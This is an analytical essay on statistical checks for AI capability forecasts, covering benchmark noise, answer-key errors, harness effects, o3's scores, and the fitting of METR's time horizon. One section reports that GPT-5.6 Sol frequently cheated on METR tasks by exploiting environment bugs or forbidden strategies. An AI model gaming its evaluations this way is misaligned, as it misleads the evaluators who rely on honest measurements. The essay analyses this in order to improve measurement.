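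Some hard tests are even smaller. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the second batch of "First Proof", ten research-level questions of which the best model got "six or seven" basically right. The standard error is about 15 points, and accepting or rejecting one doubtful proof changes the score by another ten.

These standard errors are somewhat too large for comparing models that took the same test. If the 43 problems happen to be easy, every model benefits, and the index's estimate of the benchmark's difficulty accounts for this. The remaining error comes from luck that affects one model and not the others.

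Forecasters also tend to notice the highest scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose ten equally capable models, each with a true success rate of 50%, take a 43-problem test. On average the best score will be about 62%, because the largest of ten normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors. Each model's score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but selecting the highest introduces an upward bias. The same happens when a company tests a model on twenty benchmarks and announces the best result. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. It limits the effect on the ECI by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable.

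One remedy is to shrink a surprising score towards the expected score by multiplying the gap between them by the reliability, the ratio of signal variance to total variance that Hardy and colleagues used for leaderboards. If the true success rates of comparable models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 7.6 points, the reliability is 100/(100 + 58), or 0.63. A model that scores 25 points above expectation is then probably about 16 points better than expected. This calculation assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, which makes sudden jumps very unlikely, so it shrinks them too much if they do occur. A retest on fresh problems is better, because nobody selected the second score for being high.

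### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath had many more errors than its developer, Epoch AI, expected. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and took 10% as a conservative estimate. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, errors affected 19 of the original 50 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7.

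A wrong answer key usually makes a strong model look weaker, because correct solutions are marked wrong. In the worst case, where the key rejects every correct answer on a third of the problems, a model cannot legitimately score above 67%. A model that truly solves 80% of the problems would score 53%, and one that solves 95% would score 63%. An analyst who fits the usual S-curve with a ceiling of 100% would estimate only about a quarter of the real progress between them. A score well above 67% would suggest that the model had seen the answer key, since it could hardly reproduce the wrong answers otherwise.

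Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch AI's finding that the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The similar rankings are reassuring for comparing models, but a forecast depends on the scores. A forecaster who compared old models' scores on the first version with the newest model's score on the second would mistake the correction for progress. Epoch AI has since added corrected scores for a selection of notable models, so forecasters can fit a trend to scores from a single version.

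### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score also depends on how few actions it needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one *harness* (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

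With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. These features affected scores far more than how long the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting. Its scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings, and most of those runs cost more.

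The 99.9% is also the best of six runs with the adapter, and those runs averaged 98.3%. Reporting the best run instead of the average therefore added less than two points, while changing the harness added 37.

OpenAI had already published evidence of the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports of Astra's release still compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made the same comparison.

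On the Standard harness alone, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. If OpenAI's tripling also applies to the games behind the 7.8%, Sol would have scored roughly 23% with an adapter, against Astra's 99.9%. The jump is very large in both comparisons, so the harness alone doesn't explain it. But an index that used 99.9% for Astra and Standard scores for every other model would count 37 points that came from software as model capability.

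Which harness to use depends on the forecast. A forecast of the trend across companies should use the Standard harness, because it treats all models alike. A forecast of what customers can do with OpenAI's products should use the adapter, since those products include the features it relies on. ARC Prize now reports scores from both.

### OpenAI's o3, from announcement to release

In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks from ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that people find easy. With about 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5%. The best GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. The standard error at 75.7% is about 4 points, so a lucky selection of tasks couldn't explain the jump.

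To get the high score, though, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per task by ARC Prize's later pricing. A person would have charged about $5. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set.

OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model exceeded 2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the company's Mark Chen as saying that o3 achieved this "in aggressive test-time compute settings". A month later, Fortune (2025) reported on a controversy over OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and had access to all the problems and solutions except a holdout set of 50. OpenAI could therefore have trained on the answers, though its access is not evidence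 that it did.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Gülen's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025) reports that Epoch AI measured 10% on FrontierMath. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and other products, with less computation available per task. OpenAI also had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI.

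At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize excluded this result from its leaderboard because too many answers were missing, and warned that the 82% probably overstated the model's ability, since the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. The score on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 30%, if the model failed every missing task, to 93%, if it solved them all.

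A forecast of what customers could buy in spring 2025 would have been badly wrong if it had relied on the December scores, but the scores were a much better guide to where the technology was going. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and 98% for Astra on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath. So within 21 months, released models had passed even o3's most expensive result.

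### When the extreme score is the evidence

A forecaster who dismissed o3's scores in December 2024 would have kept a trend that was too slow. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their index from the models available at the start of September 2024, and the extrapolation slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They attribute this to the spread of reasoning models. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and o3 was an early one.

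Scores on a hard benchmark can barely rise for years and then jump when a new method appears. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *stagnated*, as opposed to saturated, when the leading models cluster together at a low score, and they expect that a paradigm shift such as reasoning models can make it useful again. ARC-AGI-1 fits this description well. Because earlier scores were all low, its first high score was bound to be an outlier whether or not it was correct.

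Removing the hard benchmark makes this kind of change very hard to see. In the five-benchmark example, suppose the next model is 1.7 units better, about three years of progress at the usual rate. Its score on the hard benchmark would rise from 30% to 70%. Its scores on the other four would rise from 98% to 99.6%, or not at all if 2% of the answers in the keys are wrong. The forecast without the hard benchmark would look steady only because the remaining tests can't measure the improvement.

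Removing the hard benchmark widens the interval around the model's estimated capability. The standard error almost doubles under binomial noise and becomes more than five times as large under the equal noise that least squares assumes.

Treating every jump as a real acceleration would be no better. Ho and colleagues tested a procedure that looks for a sudden steepening in the trend of their index. In simulated data where the speed of progress doubled, it usually detected the change within two to three months, provided the noise was moderate and all models had sped up. When there was no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a real acceleration has a 10% chance beforehand and the procedure never misses one, an alarm raises the probability to only about 23%, which is enough to justify further tests but not to replace the old forecast.

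### Telling an error from news

Someone independent should also repeat the measurement, though an independent result alone doesn't settle what the score means. ARC Prize itself obtained o3's 75.7%, so the score was genuine, but nobody outside OpenAI could get it from the released model. The tester should therefore run the model twice, once under the announced conditions to check for measurement error, and once with the public version at a normal budget to see whether the score applies to a model people can use.

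OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, solved 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool, but Epoch AI got 11%. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that his team was "pretty sure" there was no publicly available way to get the higher score. However, he had read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run and found that the model was often good at catching its own mistakes.

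A holdout set can show whether the model had seen the answers, but only if seeing them raised its score a lot. With 50 hidden questions, 250 accessible ones and an overall score of 25%, the standard error of the gap between the scores on the two parts is 6.7 points. The gap would have to exceed 13 points, more than half the overall score, to be statistically significant.

A second hard benchmark shows whether the ability extends beyond the first. Its tasks should be different, preferably in a different format, and the model must be able to solve some of them, since a score of 0% on an impossible test is uninformative. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recalls that after o3 scored 25%, Glazer expected the model to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. The essay's author, a former Olympiad medallist, then tried o3-mini on proof problems and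 judged it weaker than a good ninth-grader. FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, such as an integer, and the author suspects that some need fewer ideas than their difficulty suggests. The comparison is imperfect because the author used the ordinary chat version, without the long reasoning behind OpenAI's score.

In December 2024, ARC Prize expected that o3, even with a lot of computation, would score perhaps under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles. The released version of o3 scored below 3% at low and medium effort. That was good evidence against a general breakthrough in such puzzles at an ordinary price.

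Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives forecasters 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can't have memorised a solution. Epoch AI cautions that the problems don't represent all fields of mathematics, so a poor result on them would not refute a high score on FrontierMath.

Breaking down the existing results by difficulty level can help check an extreme score without new tests. Suppose a benchmark has three levels, each one unit harder than the last. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model that solves 50% of the easiest level should solve 27% of the middle one and 12% of the hardest. If its capability rises by one unit, it should solve 73%, 50% and 27%. A jump confined to the hardest level would suggest leaked answers or problems assigned to the wrong level.

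Among the FrontierMath problems that models had solved, Epoch AI found the expected decline across tiers. OpenAI, however, reported that o3-mini scored 28% on the hardest of the three tiers and 32% overall. In Epoch AI's own test, a version of o3-mini with medium effort did much better on the first tier than on the other two. Because OpenAI's two scores were so close, 32% was a poor basis for judging how difficult a problem the model could solve. The small gap doesn't prove that anything was wrong with OpenAI's run, as longer reasoning may help most on hard problems.

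The forecaster can also wait for the next models to see whether the extreme score was luck. Suppose the trend predicts 30% on a 43-problem test and a new model scores 55%. If that was mostly luck, a comparable successor should score around 32%. If the gain was real, the successor should score at least 55%. A forecaster who judges by whether the successor lands above or below the midpoint of those two scores would be wrong only about one time in fifteen. A successor from another company is a better test, because the same company may repeat its mistake or train on the same leaked questions. Until the successor's score is available, the forecaster can publish two dates, one calculated with the extreme score and one without it.

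By these checks, Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger than o3's results were in December 2024. ARC Prize ran the test, and the jump is also very large on the Standard harness. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so the high score doesn't come from a few lucky games. Astra also scored 98% on FrontierMath, another hard benchmark, though that result comes from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. It is less clear what the ARC-AGI-3 score means for work outside games, since ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

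## Checks within one benchmark: tasks, scoring and curve fit

A forecaster who relies only on METR's time horizon can still check the forecast by varying how the horizon is calculated. Different choices of tasks, scoring rule, human completion times or fitted curve can halve a leading model's horizon, but they usually affect the long-run growth rate much less. METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can run these checks too.

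### From task results to a horizon

METR models the probability p that an AI model succeeds at a task as

p = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here σ is the same logistic function that Ho and colleagues use, and t is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. The slope β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. METR uses human time as its measure of difficulty, which Ho and colleagues have to estimate from the models' scores.

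The horizon at any other success rate q follows from the same two numbers:

horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For q = 80%, the time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which gives a slope of about 0.6 with natural logarithms. On that curve, the model has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 91% for a 15-minute task and 37% for a 30-hour task. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data cover very little of the curve below 50%. Results on much shorter tasks therefore help determine where the curve crosses 50%.

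METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so four variants of one task together count as two tasks.

The confidence interval comes from a *bootstrap*, which imitates the luck of the draw by resampling the data:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite. Some families appear twice and others not at all.
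2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Resampling single attempts would make the interval far too narrow, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. For example, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at another third.

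The bootstrap keeps the human times, the scoring rule and the type of curve fixed, so the interval doesn't account for errors in any of them. The bootstrap also treats each model separately. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, according to a note written for METR by one of the original study's main authors.

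### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the suite's tasks are public, along with their solutions. These are one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 tasks from HCAST (the main body of the suite) and all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The public listings include a request that developers not train on these tasks, but a model may have been trained on them anyway.

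In March 2026, METR refitted every model's horizon without these 34 tasks. Most 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR looked for the cause in the public tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had not solved every time:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
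| RE-Bench: Rust programming contests | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fixing an embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |

METR concludes that RE-Bench accounts for almost all of the difference. The fifth RE-Bench task is missing from the table because Opus 4.5 already solved it every time.

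The available evidence is against leaked solutions as the explanation for this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks are optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did very well on others that Anthropic reported. METR suspects that the result just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

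That reading is plausible, since 7 hours 11 minutes is well inside the model's 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. A different draw of tasks could easily have produced a drop this large without a leak. But much of the evidence against a leak comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, and its statement doesn't rule out training on similar tasks. A better test would be to give Opus 4.6 new private optimisation problems. If it solved them as reliably as it solves RE-Bench, the skill would be real.

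Even then, the forecaster would have to decide how much optimisation work belongs in the suite. Someone forecasting the automation of AI research has good reason to keep RE-Bench, because optimisation is a large part of that research. For a forecast about software engineering in general, the lower figure may be more representative.

### Replacing tasks

METR ran a larger test of this kind when it expanded its suite in January 2026. According to METR, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and o3's by 29%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Nearly all the new values were inside the old intervals. One of the GPT-4 versions was just outside, at 3.6 minutes against an old lower limit of 4.0.

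Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An analyst who changes the tasks should therefore check whether the shifts in the estimates are related to the models' release dates.

METR also switched to different software for running the models, and tested the effect by running five models on the old tasks with both systems. With the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Chance may explain part of these differences, but GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher task scores with the old software. METR attributes only a small share of the January changes to the switch.

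The newer suite that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November comes with its own robustness checks. The percentages from METR's March analysis don't carry over to it, because they depend heavily on how few long tasks the earlier suite had. METR's November evaluations also include work that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people. For tasks like these, a robustness check can also vary the human graders, for example by having a second group score the same answers.

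### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide which ones to rescore. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By default, it scores such runs as failures.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule decided the result. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

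| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose a model attempts one long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly twice and cheating five times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 60% if the analyst discards them and 80% if they count as successes. When a scoring rule raises the success rates on the longest tasks above 50%, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond theirs. The values of 71 and 270 hours are far outside the range of the tasks, so they depend almost entirely on the assumed curve.

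None of the rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure probably understates its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for fooling the scorer. Discarding the runs would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but a model may cheat mainly when it can't solve a task, which would make the remaining runs too favourable. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

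METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models by relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as new evidence for the trend.

An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by stating the rules more clearly, repairing the exploitable tasks and testing the model again. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and of the agent software's prompts affects how often models cheat. If cheating becomes more common over time, the standard rule lowers newer models' horizons more than older ones' and makes progress look slower than it is.

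### Changing the curve

METR's March analysis followed the discovery of a mistake in the fit. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation included a *regularisation* term, a penalty on β² that favours shallow curves. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so the penalty inflated its 50% horizon. It had the opposite effect for weak models, which made progress look slightly faster than it was. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

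Failures on very easy tasks cause a similar problem. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

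METR then tried about a dozen other methods. Some allow for a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, others use a curve with thicker tails, and a few average the success rates on tasks of similar length. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimates for most models changed less than those for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the upper end of the suite.

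METR compared the methods by testing how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. For every model and every task family, METR refitted the curve without that family and predicted the model's success rates on the omitted tasks. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best on both measures of error. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope predicts better than METR's usual fit on 11 of 12 measures. The published figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore probably too high. But the leave-one-family-out errors come from tasks of up to 30 hours, most of them much shorter, so they don't establish which curve is right for longer tasks.

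Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve that all 26 models share, and this improved the predictions again. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each model, which did not help, probably because there was too little data to fit each curve.

The shared curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for AI models, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the flat region between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. METR's chart therefore makes progress in those two years look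 larger than the increase in difficulty justifies. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Errors in the human times

The formula treats t as exact, but METR often knows it only roughly. People typically made about four attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the 29% of tasks with no valid measurements, it uses an expert's estimate.

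METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of 3 of the true time, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Errors of this size bias the horizons of the strongest models upwards, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have recorded times that are too long. For example, if ten tasks each take 8 hours but errors spread their recorded times from 3 to 20 hours, a model that solves the task recorded at 20 hours gets credit for 12 hours too many.

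In the first of two corrections, METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of the lengths of a few long tasks can't be the main reason for the high values.

The other correction, *SIMEX*, adds more random errors to the human times, measures how the horizon changes and extrapolates back to what it would be with no errors. For Opus 4.6, doubling the error variance raised the horizon by a little over half on average, so removing the existing errors should lower it by 36%. The extrapolation is shaky because individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Overall, METR estimates a reduction of about 30% for leading models, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

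These corrections overlap, as METR's results for Opus 4.6 show:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Shared slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Error correction | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, error correction | 5 h 20 min |
| Private tasks, error correction, shared slope | 5 h 36 min |

Applied separately, the shared slope lowers the horizon by 30%, the error correction by 36% and the removal of public tasks by 40%. Compounding those reductions would give a horizon of 3.2 hours, but applying all three changes together gives 5.6 hours. With a shared slope, correcting the human times makes very little difference. Measuring the joint effect of several changes therefore requires applying them together.

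METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a failure after ten hours may also mean that the task takes longer than ten hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures increases horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's task times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

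The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, since an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could affect the growth rate but can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the newest models' horizons are too low compared with earlier ones.

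### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In December 2025, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5, and a critic counted the tasks behind the year's progress. Most of that progress was between horizons of one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so solving one or two more could noticeably raise a model's horizon. METR had also published short descriptions of the tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. AI companies were already training their models for such work, so the horizon might rise faster than ability in other areas.

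The critic's example of a poor fit was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but none of the six or so that take two to four. The logistic curve passed below the first result and above the second, and put the model's horizon at 59 minutes.

Defenders of the chart replied that errors of this kind barely affect a trend on a logarithmic scale. One of them had estimated horizons from local averages of success rates instead of a logistic curve, and found wider intervals but a similar trend. METR similarly argues in its note that errors in the human times, even ones that grow with task length, would have little effect on the long-run doubling time because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

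The reply is convincing for the long-run trend. The time horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. If o3's true horizon were half as long, there would be 10.7 doublings, and a line between the two models would be only 9% less steep. The slope of a regression on all the models would change even less.

The same error matters much more over a short period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, or 2.4 doublings. Halving the last value would remove one doubling, about two-fifths of the measured growth. The note acknowledges a version of this problem, which Tom Cunningham of METR had pointed out. Most long tasks have no measured human times, so if METR's estimates of those times are consistently too high or too low, it may misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

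The logarithmic scale also doesn't help if companies train more each year on the kinds of tasks in the suite, because this inflates newer models' horizons more than older ones'. Only tasks that developers aren't targeting could reveal this effect. The reply also doesn't make any single horizon more precise. METR's note agrees with the critic on this point, and its author has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

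### The smallest set that reverses a conclusion

The checks so far remove tasks that an analyst already had a reason to doubt. An analyst can also search for the few observations on which a conclusion most depends. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a fast way to do this for economic studies. For a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, their method looks for the set of observations whose removal changes the result most. It can also estimate the smallest share whose removal would reverse a conclusion.

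Trying every set is impractical. A dataset of 400 observations has about a billion sets of four, and at one second per analysis, checking them all would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight is reduced slightly.
2. Sort the observations by this influence.
3. Remove the ones that push the result furthest towards a reversal.
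4. Repeat the full analysis without them.

If the conclusion reverses in the final step, the refit, it certainly depends on those observations. If it doesn't reverse, the approximation may have missed another set that would reverse it.

The method can uncover masking, which one-at-a-time removal misses. In the earlier example with six benchmarks, leading models gain 10, 11, 9, 10, 35 and 35 points a year, an average of 18.3. Suppose the conclusion is that the next 30 points will take less than two and a half years, which requires an average above 12. Each fast benchmark has an influence of (35 − 18.3)/6, or 2.8 points, far more than any other. The approximation predicts that removing both would lower the average to 12.8, still just above 12, but refitting without them gives 10, which lengthens the forecast to three years.

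In a study of small loans in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profits was positive or negative. Other economic results survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. Fragile results can occur in large datasets whenever the effect is small compared with the noise, even without outliers or a bad statistical model, and ordinary standard errors don't reveal them. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding such results but recommend more caution in applying them to even slightly different populations.

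*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to leaderboards of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard gives each model a score θ, on the assumption that model i beats model j with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain the difference, but the gap between the top two models also matters. When two models are almost tied, removing a few votes can change which comes first. Swapping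 them hardly changes the best score, so a forecast based on that score could be robust even though the ranking isn't.

An analyst could find how few whole tasks must be removed from METR's suite to bring Opus 4.6's horizon below eight hours, a working day. The public-task test shows that removing 34 of the 228 is enough. Since four RE-Bench tasks account for most of that drop, removing far fewer may be enough. The analyst should then read the tasks in the smallest set found. If they share a flaw, such as a leaked solution or a badly estimated human time, that is a reason to correct them. If they are sound, the original horizon of more than eight hours is still the best estimate from this suite, but a suite with slightly different tasks could easily give a lower one.

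## Checks on the extrapolation: current level, growth rate and target

Dropping tasks or changing the fitted curve moves a forecast date only by changing a number in the extrapolation. For exponential growth there are three such numbers: the leading model's current score, the doubling time and the target level. They give the date as

forecast date = current date + d × log₂(target level ÷ current level)

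Here d is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. A work month of 167 hours is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings.

How long those doublings take depends on which past models the trend includes. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three starting years (95% intervals in brackets, where METR gave them):

| Start of trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Wait from 12 to 167 hours, enlarged suite |
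|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | about 747 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | about 498 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 338 days |

Counting from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, the three waits end in February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027.

The starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the choice of task suite does. The long trend hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old interval, but this is less reassuring than it looks because, as METR points out, those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites overlap a lot.

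METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve fit. All these rates predate that correction, so a refit would probably show somewhat slower growth.

### How an error in each number moves the date

An error in the current level shifts the forecast date by the same amount of time however distant the target is. If the true level is half the measured one, the forecast is one doubling time too early. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, which adds 0.74 doublings. That delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about 66, 97 or 145 days, depending on which of the three growth rates the forecaster uses. Doubling the target also delays the date by one doubling time.

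An error in the doubling time, by contrast, lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally, so it matters more for more distant targets. Going from METR's fastest rate to its slowest delays the one-month date by 409 days and the date for a 2,000-hour work year, which is 7.4 doublings away, by 793 days. Leaving out the public tasks still delays the work-year date by at most 145 days.

For a near target, uncertainty in a single model's score can matter more than statistical uncertainty in the trend. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, the two ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 give dates 16 months apart for reaching a one-month horizon. The two ends of the interval for the doubling time since 2023 give dates less than seven months apart.

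### One outlier can cause two errors

These calculations change one number at a time, but a forecast usually uses a new model's score twice, as the current level and as a point on the trend line. Suppose seven leading models came out four months apart, and true horizons double every four months. The target is five doublings above the newest model's true horizon, so the correct wait is 20 months.

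Now suppose that luck makes the newest model's score twice as high as it should be. The target seems to be only four doublings away, which shortens the forecast to 16 months. The high score also tilts the fitted line. If a score is e doublings too high, the slope of an ordinary regression changes by

e × (t − t̄) ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t is the model's release date and t̄ is the average date of all the models. Here that is 12/448, or 0.027 doublings a month on top of the true 0.25. The estimated doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.6, and the forecast falls to 14.5 months. The outlier has moved the date by five and a half months, of which one and a half come from the growth rate.

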